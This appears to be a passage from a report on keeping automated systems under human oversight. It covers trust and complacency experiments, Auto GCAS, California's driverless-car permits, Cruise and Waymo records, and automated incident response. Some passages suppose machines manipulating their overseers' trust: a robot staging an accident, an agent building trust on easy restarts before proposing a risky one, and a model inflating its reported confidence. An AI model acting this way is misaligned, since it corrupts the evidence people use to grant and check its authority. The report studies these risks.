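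Rare failures are harder still to study. If a program fails once in 5,000 restarts, a 300-trial experiment has a 6% chance of containing a failure. Researchers therefore use aids that fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and participants can learn from experience how good the aid is. An engineer working with the real program may go a year without seeing a failure to learn from, so paying closer attention would not help much. The engineer can judge the program only by knowing how it works and where its methods stop being valid, and few of these experiments gave participants that knowledge.

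## Experiments on adjusting autonomy and operators' trust

When engineers have stopped checking a program, their organisation can change how much of the work the program does, or it can leave the program alone and change what the engineers know and believe about it. Experimenters have tried both, mostly with simulators and student volunteers.

### Handing a task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a remedy for complacency. People flew three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator, steering and managing fuel while an automated routine monitored the engines and missed some failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been catching too few of the failures the routine missed took over.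 A control group left the engines to the routine throughout.

Every group caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups given a manual period caught significantly more after it. In a review of the field, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, puts the improvement at about 66%. If people had been catching three failures in ten, they would then catch about five, which is still poor monitoring.

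Giving a period of manual control only to the people who needed it had no obvious advantage over giving it to everybody at a fixed time. The experiment does not show whether the benefit came from renewed practice at reading the engine display or from a reminder that engines do fail. It also followed people for only 40 minutes afterwards. The shop could have its engineers diagnose dead instances from the raw monitoring data for an hour each week, but it would have to test how long the effect lasts. The NRC found no other experiment that directly tested whether changing the level of automation helps people notice its failures.

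### What should trigger a change of level

Most research on adaptive automation aims instead to give people more help when they are struggling, so the system needs some sign that they are.

Automation can be switched on when an operator's performance drops. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. People supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle while answering radio messages and watching for icon movements on a map, which are easy to miss when attention is elsewhere. Some people identified the drone's targets by hand, some always had an automatic target recogniser, and some got the recogniser only when they were missing too many icon movements. People did better with either kind of help than by hand. Those with the part-time recogniser noticed more icon movements and reported less workload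 than those who had it all the time.

A performance trigger acts only after someone is already doing badly, but physiological measures might give earlier warning. In one experiment the NRC describes, people tracked a moving target and received help when their brain activity indicated a rising workload. Each person in a comparison group received help on the same schedule as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own workload. A third group received help at random. The first group tracked best and reported the least workload. Since the matched partners got the same amount of help, its timing must have made the difference. Brain activity can change within seconds, though, so a system that follows it too closely will keep switching help on and off. Designers can add a short delay to prevent this, much as a promotion rule can require several good scores in a row.

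The simplest trigger for changing the level of autonomy is the operator's own request. People supervising several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves than when their performance determined it, but they also reported a higher workload. With a simulated robot arm, combining the two triggers improved performance and reduced workload. People preferred their own command as a single trigger because automatic changes sometimes confused them.

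In a four-hour test with 36 people, partly under loud noise, performance did not clearly differ whether operators chose the level of automation themselves or one of two automatic triggers set it. But people whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. This is understandable, since every change was feedback on how they were doing.

The NRC concludes that there is too little research to recommend one trigger over another. Several of the favourable experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so the benefits they found may come from automation itself rather than from adapting it.

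Workload triggers also pose a problem for an organisation that ties authority to a track record. They raise a system's authority because the person is busy, which is no evidence that the system has become more reliable. In the shop, an engineer with forty alerts open would get a restart program that acts alone. But forty alerts at once may well mean that the database is overloaded, which is when restarts do the most harm. A workload trigger is safer if it can only adjust authority within limits that the program's record under those conditions already supports.

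### More automation, worse recovery

In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, researchers examined the effects of raising the degree of automation, either by giving the machine a higher level of control or by having it take over later stages of the work. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a correlation that ranges from +1, when a measure rises with every step up in automation, to −1, when it falls with every step.

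| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, or knowing what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tends to help people while it works and leave them worse off when it stops working. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. All the results were statistically significant except the one for workload, which narrowly missed.

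The trade-off seemed much sharper in six experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that also selects an action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If it holds up, the shop crossed the important boundary on the first day. The message "Instance 112 has not answered for thirty seconds" leaves the engineer to decide what to do, whereas with "Restart instance 112" the system has already selected the action, even though the engineer still types the command.

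Rank correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect, but a manager also needs to know its size. Suppose that letting the program act alone saves $5 of an engineer's time per restart but adds $2,000 to the cost of each failure, because the engineer takes longer to understand what happened. The change saves money only if fewer than about one restart in 400 fails. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 1,200 restarts without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. The $2,000 figure is hard to obtain because the shop can measure it only by letting the program fail or by staging a failure.

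Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. They did not find it, and concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their own meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their best argument is that the simulator study didn't test a failure of the automation. The automation guided operators through procedures, and it kept working while a valve in the simulated plant failed to close. More helpful guidance might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the guidance itself breaks down or gives bad advice. The study also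 had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved at higher degrees of automation.

These objections weaken the challenge but don't show that the effect occurs among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. The distinction between a fault in the plant and a fault in the automation is still useful. To test whether its engineers can cope without the restart program, the shop would need a drill in which the program itself is missing or wrong, not one in which only an instance has died.

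### Skills that nobody practises

Someone who takes over from a machine may not know its current state, which psychologists call being out of the loop. They may also have forgotten how to do the task. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described this second problem in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation. Designers automate the routine work and leave the person to deal with whatever the machine cannot handle. The person loses the daily practice that maintained their skill, but needs that skill for unusually difficult cases. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but later operators will not have that experience.

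Experiments lasting a few hours are better at detecting the first problem. In one experiment that the NRC reviews, students looked after a simulated life-support system with a program that helped them manage faults but gave no support in 10% of trials. When the program had previously only guided their search for faults, they performed fairly consistently without it. When it had diagnosed faults and recommended or carried out repairs, they did worse without it, partly because they had changed how they gathered information.

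Another experiment with a simulated spacecraft found some loss of manual skill, but only at level 5, where the program diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair once the operator clicked to approve it. At every level of automation, people followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they received it.

These two problems need different remedies. A clear display of what the restart program is doing can bring an engineer up to date in a minute, but it will not teach them to restart a database by hand. They need to practice that, including on cases the program gets wrong.

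### Showing how sure the system is

Knowing a system's average reliability does not help people decide whether to believe it in a particular case. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested the effect of also showing people a system's current confidence. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised on how to respond. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others also saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

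This result is among the more convincing in the field because the participants were professionals and the experiment measured whether the aircraft stalled. The display showed them how the system's reliability changed over time, which a yearly average does not show.

Language models often give users no confidence display, only the tone and length of the answer, which are a poor substitute. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. But the experiment measured how likely people thought an answer was to be correct, and someone can change that estimate and still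 accept the answer.

A confidence display also has to be accurate. A model rewarded in training for winning approval may report too much confidence, and the engineer will see that inflated figure on the display. Lebiere and colleagues point out that an attacker could degrade an aid while leaving its display unchanged. People who had learned to rely on the display would be worse off than people who had never had one, at least until they noticed the errors.

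### A cue at the moment of overtrust

An operator may stop looking at a display that is always there. In a method published in 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada therefore tried showing a cue only when someone seemed to be trusting the automation too much. They judged this from what people did instead of asking how they felt. If someone used the automation when it was less likely to be right than they were, the researchers counted this as overtrust and the cue appeared.

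In an online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could do each inspection themselves or leave it to the drone, which became less reliable in bad weather. When people had been trusting the drone too much, simple cues shown at the right moments significantly improved their choices.

The method requires current estimates of how reliable the machine and the person are. The experimenters could set the drone's reliability, but the shop would have to estimate its restart program's. If the shop knew that the program had become less reliable than its engineers, it could withdraw the program's authority. A cue makes more sense when the evidence is too weak to justify doing so. For example, three restarted instances may have failed again within a minute, which could be a coincidence or a bad release. The cue would prompt the engineer to investigate without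 changing the program's formal authority.

### Warning people in advance

Two driving-simulator studies examined how trust in an automated car changes when the car fails early in a person's use of it. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. In the first study, with 31 people, half experienced a malfunction in which the car slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre.

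In the second study, some of the 47 participants were told beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced such a stop during practice. When the malfunction came, their trust barely changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. Among participants who weren't warned, it went from 5.60 to 5.13 and then to 5.55. The warning did not significantly lower trust before the drive, which should reassure companies that hesitate to tell customers about their products' limits.

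Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers found a significant dip only in the group that had no warning, which is weaker than showing that the two groups differ. They also combined the warning with practice, so either could have produced the effect.

A steady rating after a failure can be appropriate if the person already knew that such failures happen. The others' ratings recovered quickly, which is harder to defend because nobody had repaired the car and it would presumably have stopped for the next white lorry too. The main safety reason for telling people about the lorries is so that they watch for them, but the studies did not test whether people who knew did so.

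### Repairing trust after an error

If trust can recover when nothing has been repaired, a system may be able to speed up the recovery by what it says. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 319 people in a virtual office building. A robot guided each person badly, then offered to lead the way out when an emergency began. The robot could restore trust by apologizing, promising to do better or giving an extra reason to trust it if it did so when asking to be followed again, but not if it did so immediately after the mistake.

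The finding about timing is useful to designers, but it should worry whoever is responsible for the building. A robot's promise to do better does not improve its navigation, so someone who follows the robot because of the promise is relying on it more without any more evidence that it can find the way.

Some recovery of trust is justified even without a repair. Suppose the restart program makes its first mistake after 500 clean restarts. An engineer who began with no opinion about its reliability would raise the estimated chance of failure on the next restart from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Switching the program off for good would be an overreaction if 0.4% is tolerable. But restoring full trust after an apology would also be wrong, because the estimated failure rate has doubled.

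A better message would give the cause and the change: the program killed a healthy instance because it waited only thirty seconds, and it now waits two minutes. An engineer can check both claims. The shop could also test its messages by comparing how much engineers rely on the program after a message with a fix and after one without. If their reliance recovers equally in both cases, the message is restoring trust even when the program has not improved.

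### Machines that plan around a person's trust

Some researchers have designed machines to account for people's trust when planning. Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues did this in 2018 with a robot that cleared a table alongside a person. The objects included plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for something, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

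The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible level and updates it from what the person does. Suppose it considers high and low trust equally likely. People with high trust let it take the glass 80% of the time, and people with low trust 30% of the time. If the person lets it take the glass, the probability of high trust rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If the person steps in, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%.

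The robot chooses which object to pick up next. Its model also predicts how success or failure with each object will change the person's trust, so it can plan several moves ahead. If the model predicts that the person will step in to protect the glass, the robot can move the bottles first to show that it is competent and leave the glass until later. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 people with a real robot, planning around trust improved the team's performance. The researchers concluded that maximising trust may not improve performance, because a person who trusts a clumsy robot won't step in to stop it from breaking things.

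This strategy resembles a system earning authority through its track record, and has the same weakness. Moving ten bottles safely is poor evidence that the system can move glasses, even if it is good evidence that it can move more bottles. An AI agent that could choose its own tasks could build up an engineer's trust on easy restarts before proposing a difficult one.

In 2025 Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested an AI assistant that adjusted its explanations to users' trust. When trust was low, it explained why its advice might be right, and when trust was high, it explained why its advice might be wrong. Laypeople used it to answer science questions, and doctors used it to make diagnoses. Inappropriate reliance, meaning accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, fell by up to 38%, and decision accuracy improved by up to 20%. These are the best results across the conditions, so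 a typical improvement would be smaller. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

Lebiere and colleagues discuss changing what a display shows based on their memory model's predictions of an operator's trust, but they did not test a controller that does this.

### When steering trust becomes manipulation

A machine that can predict how its actions will change someone's trust can be designed to aim for any level of trust, including one that suits its manufacturer. A company that earns money each time people use its agent has a reason to aim too high. Users may not know that the machine is influencing their trust, in which case they cannot object.

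Defenders can reply that every interface influences trust, whether or not its designer thought about it. A system that never shows its uncertainty, for example, usually leads people to overtrust it. On this view, influencing trust is acceptable if the aim is to match it to the system's real reliability and the information used is true.

The reply works well for the pilots' confidence display, which would be just as useful if the pilots knew exactly why it was there. It works less well for the table-clearing robot. If the robot is bad with glasses and the person trusts it too much, it could lower that trust by deliberately dropping a bottle. The person's trust would then be more accurate, but only because the robot had staged an accident, and they would probably be annoyed to find out. The robot could instead have told them that it is bad with glasses. A reasonable test for telling information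 from manipulation is whether the method would still work after the person learned about it, though this doesn't settle every case. Someone still has to check that the reliability figure is true, and the manufacturer is badly placed to do that alone.

Trust-steering also affects the evidence for promotion. The shop treats engineers' approvals as an independent judgement of the restart program, but if the program adjusts its messages to influence those engineers, its approval record partly reflects how persuasive it is. The shop could measure the program's reliability by what happened to the instances afterwards, or have some engineers review proposals without seeing the program's messages.

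### Effects on decisions and on ratings

Participants' ratings are a poor guide to whether an intervention worked. In one drone experiment that the NRC reviews, researchers compared two formulas for deciding when to change the level of automation. One weighted all tasks equally, and the other gave more weight to important and frequent tasks. People preferred the second formula and found its changes less disruptive, but they performed no better with it. The table therefore lists what people did separately from what they reported.

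| Intervention | What people did | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of manual monitoring | Caught more failures | – |
| Help triggered by poor performance | Noticed more changes on the map | Lower workload |
| Updated confidence display for pilots | Had fewer stalls and reversed more failed responses | Better estimates of accuracy |
| Cue at the moment of overtrust | Chose better between the drone and manual inspection | – |
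| Explanations matched to a model's confidence | Not tested | Better judgements of which answers were right |
| Advance warning about a car's limits | Not tested | Steadier trust after a malfunction |
| Explanations and pauses matched to trust | Relied less on bad advice and made more accurate decisions | – |

Most of the interventions that changed decisions gave people information they could use on the current case, such as a confidence level or a reason to doubt the advice. The period of manual work was the exception, since its effect lasted after the machine took the task back. Advance warnings may also change decisions, but a trust questionnaire would not measure this. The shop could test it by telling half of its engineers about the thirty-second limit and counting how many in each half stop a bad restart after the next slow release.

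## Field records of aircraft and road vehicles

In an experiment, the researcher sets the machine's reliability, and nobody gets hurt when it fails. Institutions that put machines in charge of aircraft and cars have to estimate reliability from tests and service records, and people may die if the estimate is wrong. The US Air Force and California have both given machines authority that used to belong to a pilot or driver, but in very different ways.

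### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

In a controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that can take control of the aircraft and prevent these accidents.

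The system finds the aircraft's position by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it begins a recovery only "at the last instant". It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

Acting so late keeps the system out of the pilot's way. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so being near the ground is not in itself a sign of trouble. But an alert pilot will normally have pulled up before the last instant. If the aircraft is still heading for the ground by then, the system only has to do better than a pilot who is about to crash, probably because they have lost control or awareness.

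Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Real emergencies are so rare that needless activations could easily outnumber useful ones, as with the shop's monitor, and many pilots would then switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, discuss a "nuisance budget", under which designers must limit unwanted activations.

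The pilot can override a recovery, which gives some protection against errors in the map or the software. But a disoriented pilot could also override a correct recovery.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on air safety, reports that development had begun by 1983 and that pilots at first resisted the system fiercely. The 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the system in flight before the Air Force began installing it across the fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Installation on the main F-16 models began in September 2014. Withholding authority from a good system can also lead to deaths. Within four months of the first installations, the system had saved two pilots, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, but two others died in the last two months of 2014 in the kind of accident it was built to prevent.

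Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company helped develop the system, but these claims are easier to check than most safety statistics. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who passed out from the force of a manoeuvre. The pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was heading for the ground, so it would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

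A count of saves does not measure how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would rule out only failure rates above 22%, at 95% confidence. The 98% figure must therefore rest mainly on tests and analysis.

### Why pilots came to accept it

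*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) examines trust in Auto-GCAS among its engineers, and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) examines it among test pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues then interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Lyons and colleagues found that the factors behind test pilots' trust were consistent with earlier research on automation. According to the ASASI slides, trust grew because of extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, a design that pilots could understand, repeated revision, and publicity for the system.

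Very few pilots will ever need the system to save them, so most must base their trust on colleagues' experiences, on knowing how it works and on how rarely it interrupts them. Interviews are a good way to learn about these reasons, but aircraft data would show more directly whether pilots rely on the system, meaning that they leave it on and don't fight a recovery.

### California's permit stages

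Driverless cars have gained authority more gradually. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over. The company can then apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally to offer a commercial service.

California's DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. They require 50,000 miles of testing at each of the two test stages, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A driverless taxi therefore needs at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can take paying passengers.

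Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is not much evidence of safety by itself. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver has an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one, and a car with four times the injury crash rate has a 47% chance.

Under its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV also asks for a safety case and operational data. The safety case must cover equipment failures, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The data for a driverless service include miles driven, collisions, hard braking and times a car got stuck. The department may consult outside experts, but it reviews a description of the safety case and does not require all the underlying evidence. The company itself certifies that its tests show the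 cars are safe.

A permit also limits the cars to the places and conditions the company has declared, and the company must certify that they cannot drive themselves outside the declared area. To change these limits, the company must update the safety case and normally test for another 25,000 miles.

The rules for software changes are looser. The DMV had proposed requiring companies that test driverless cars to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome, but it can still request the current safety case.

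The 2026 rules make it easier to reduce authority without removing it entirely. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The company has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

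### The trouble with counting disengagements

For years, California made companies report disengagements, the times when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Many people measured progress by miles per disengagement. The California DMV removed the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The reports mixed serious failures with routine and precautionary interventions.

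Suppose one company tells its safety drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes close. They do so 100 times in 10,000 miles, and two of the takeovers prevent a crash. Another company tells its drivers to wait. They take over ten times in the same distance, and five of the takeovers prevent a crash. The second company's cars are more dangerous, but its disengagement record looks ten times better. It could improve the record further by choosing easier roads. Telling its drivers to wait even longer would also improve the record, but it would make testing more dangerous. The measure can't be used for cars without a safety driver, because nobody in the car can take over.

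Companies now report hard braking, stuck cars, and system failures in which a test driver had to take over. The car industry lobbied for this change. The system-failure category covers malfunctions and degraded performance, so a car that works as designed but makes a bad decision may not clearly qualify. Reports of hard braking and collisions should catch some of those cases.

### How Cruise lost its permits

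On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. These details come from the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It gave four grounds in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023):

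- The vehicles were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.
- Its acts or omissions made testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

The misrepresentation finding concerned a video. DMV officials say Cruise showed them footage that ended at the first stop and did not mention the second movement, which they learned about from another agency. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video. The DMV's concern about the car's behaviour does not depend on which account is correct.

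Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because of where the pedestrian was. Even if a fleet's average crash rate is low, one such case can reveal a fault in other cars running the same software. For this reason, the DMV also suspended driverless testing, although the taxi had been operating under the commercial permit.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV set no end date for the suspension and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier incident involving a fire truck, according to InsideEVs.

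The suspension also exposed the DMV's dependence on Cruise for the video it needed to judge Cruise's cars. Zhang and Zhang's warning about agents that produce the evidence used to promote them also applies to companies.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest driverless record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault.

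| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of the distance driven by passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because human crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

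The figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% range for the reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 85% to 99%. For injury crashes, the figures imply about 182 compared with an expected 1,023, and the range is 79% to 85%.

Errors in the benchmark could affect the result more than chance. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment increases the reduction from 74% to 82%, so most of the reduction does not depend on it.

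Waymo staff wrote much of the peer-reviewed research behind the method. They include Kristofer Kusano and John Scanlon, whose role at the company appears in TechYes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). The company publishes its data so others can repeat the calculations.

### What independent analysts found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%.

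IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures don't contradict each other, because the studies cover different periods and kinds of crash and use different benchmarks, but they show how much a percentage can depend on what the analyst counts. For injury crashes across all four cities in the IIHS study, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

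Crashes involving driverless vehicles injure people less often partly because many of these vehicles are empty, such as taxis on their way to collect a passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the crashes severe enough for his comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless vehicle and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the first figure to 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap.

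Jang studied the outcomes of crashes, not how often they happen, so the result does not mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's lower injury rate per mile. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is good evidence that the cars have fewer severe crashes, though empty seats probably still lower the injury figures.

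Comparisons with professional drivers are still disputed. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but Miller (2026) calls the claim wrong. Waymo says no public data allow a broad comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

Effects on deaths are even harder to measure. When Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now drives far more, and its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death in the RAND calculation, but the company says it has not driven enough to measure an effect on deaths.

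Most other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can make even these comparisons for them. IIHS considers the current data too poor for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

### What the crash record cannot separate

Waymo's customers choose most of its destinations, and the company chooses where and in what conditions to offer rides. Weighting by location partly corrects for these choices. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the weighting does not correct for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

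The crash rate also depends on remote staff as well as the driving software, because staff can give a car extra information when it meets an unusual situation. The cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain little of their better record. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

Software changes are the biggest problem in judging whether the current version should have the authority it has. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases in its published crash rate. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed. It would cause about seven extra crashes, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the published reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo relies on its safety case and tests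 of each release to catch such a fault.

### Narrow authority and growing authority

Auto GCAS has full authority over the aircraft, but only for a few seconds in one kind of emergency. That authority has not widened despite the system's successes. Developers built a separate system, Auto ACAS, to prevent collisions between aircraft. Companies gave driverless cars authority over all of the driving, at first only in limited areas and with a safety driver. They then removed the safety driver and expanded to more places.

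Investigators can examine each Auto GCAS activation and judge whether the pilot would have crashed without it. A driverless car acts all the time, and nobody can identify the particular crashes it avoided, so analysts have to compare its record with a benchmark over a great many miles.

Whether a person can intervene affects what happens when the machine is wrong. An alert pilot can override Auto GCAS and keep flying. The Cruise taxi had no driver who could see the pedestrian and stop the car from pulling over.

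The online shop could use either approach for its restart program. It could let the program restart a web server only when customers are already getting errors and the engineer has not answered for ten minutes. The shop would then need to show only that the program does better than leaving the server down, which takes much less evidence than showing that it does better than an engineer who is awake.

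## Field records of automated incident response

Companies that run online services face the restart program's problem on a far larger scale. Something in a big data centre fails every day, so these companies can build a record much faster than an air force can, and most mistakes interrupt service for only a few minutes. But few publications report measurements of what happened when software acted on a live service. The best record comes from a Microsoft system that could choose from only a handful of actions.

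### From alert to recovery

An incident is a period when a service misses its performance target or is in real danger of missing it. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in incident response, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the response into six stages: detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning.

In one example, a new release of a payment service keeps data in memory that it should discard. As the memory fills up, payments slow down. The checkout program retries the slow payments, which adds traffic and slows them further, until response times miss the target.

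Suppose a new release fills the memory of a payment service's instances, which slows responses and creates a backlog of orders. Detection is the alert that follows. In triage, someone groups it with the other alerts from the same fault and assigns them to a team. Localisation narrows the search to the payment service, and diagnosis explains how the release caused the delay. For mitigation, the team could restart the payment instances, but the release would soon fill their memory again. Going back to the previous release removes the cause. Someone then has to check that response times are back on target and the backlog has cleared, because the incident isn't over until both have happened. In the learning stage, the team might add a test that would catch the same fault in a future release.

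Software can have different authority at each stage. It might watch the memory figures and raise the alert, with no power to change the service. It might advise the engineer to go back to the old release, or prepare the change and wait for approval. It might also make the change alone and then check the backlog. A company could reasonably let software handle detection and triage alone while a person approves every mitigation.

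Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *STRATUS* that operators can mitigate a failure before diagnosing it, for example by moving work off a faulty machine without knowing which part is faulty. This saves time, but it makes an automated system's track record harder to interpret, because a restart can end the symptoms even if the system hasn't identified the fault.

### Runbooks, rollbacks, canaries and error budgets

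A runbook is a written procedure for a known kind of incident. It lists what to check, which commands to run and when to call for help. A program that can only carry out runbook steps has authority only over incidents that somebody foresaw. Runbooks also go out of date, and a procedure that was safe last year may be dangerous after a change to the database. Zhao and colleagues therefore want each runbook to have an owner, a list of the software versions it applies to and the date it was last validated.

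A rollback restores the earlier state of whatever the program changed. This limits the harm from many mistakes, but it can't recover an order lost in a bad restart.

A canary is a trial of a change on a small part of a live service. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a minute on its 200 instances, and a bad setting makes one request in 1,000 fail. If the program changes every instance, ten customers a minute will see an error. If it changes only two, one customer will see an error every ten minutes. This reduces the harm a hundredfold but also makes the fault slower to detect, because errors appear at a hundredth of the rate. A five-minute canary would miss this fault about 61% of the time, and the shop would need to run it for half an hour to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

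An error budget is the amount of failure that a service's target allows. If the shop's target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, its budget for a 30-day month is 432,000 failed requests, or about 43 minutes of complete outage. Teams commonly stop making risky changes once they have used up the budget. The shop could also give the restart program its own share, say 5%. Once the program's mistakes had used up that share, the shop would require approval for every restart for the rest of the month.

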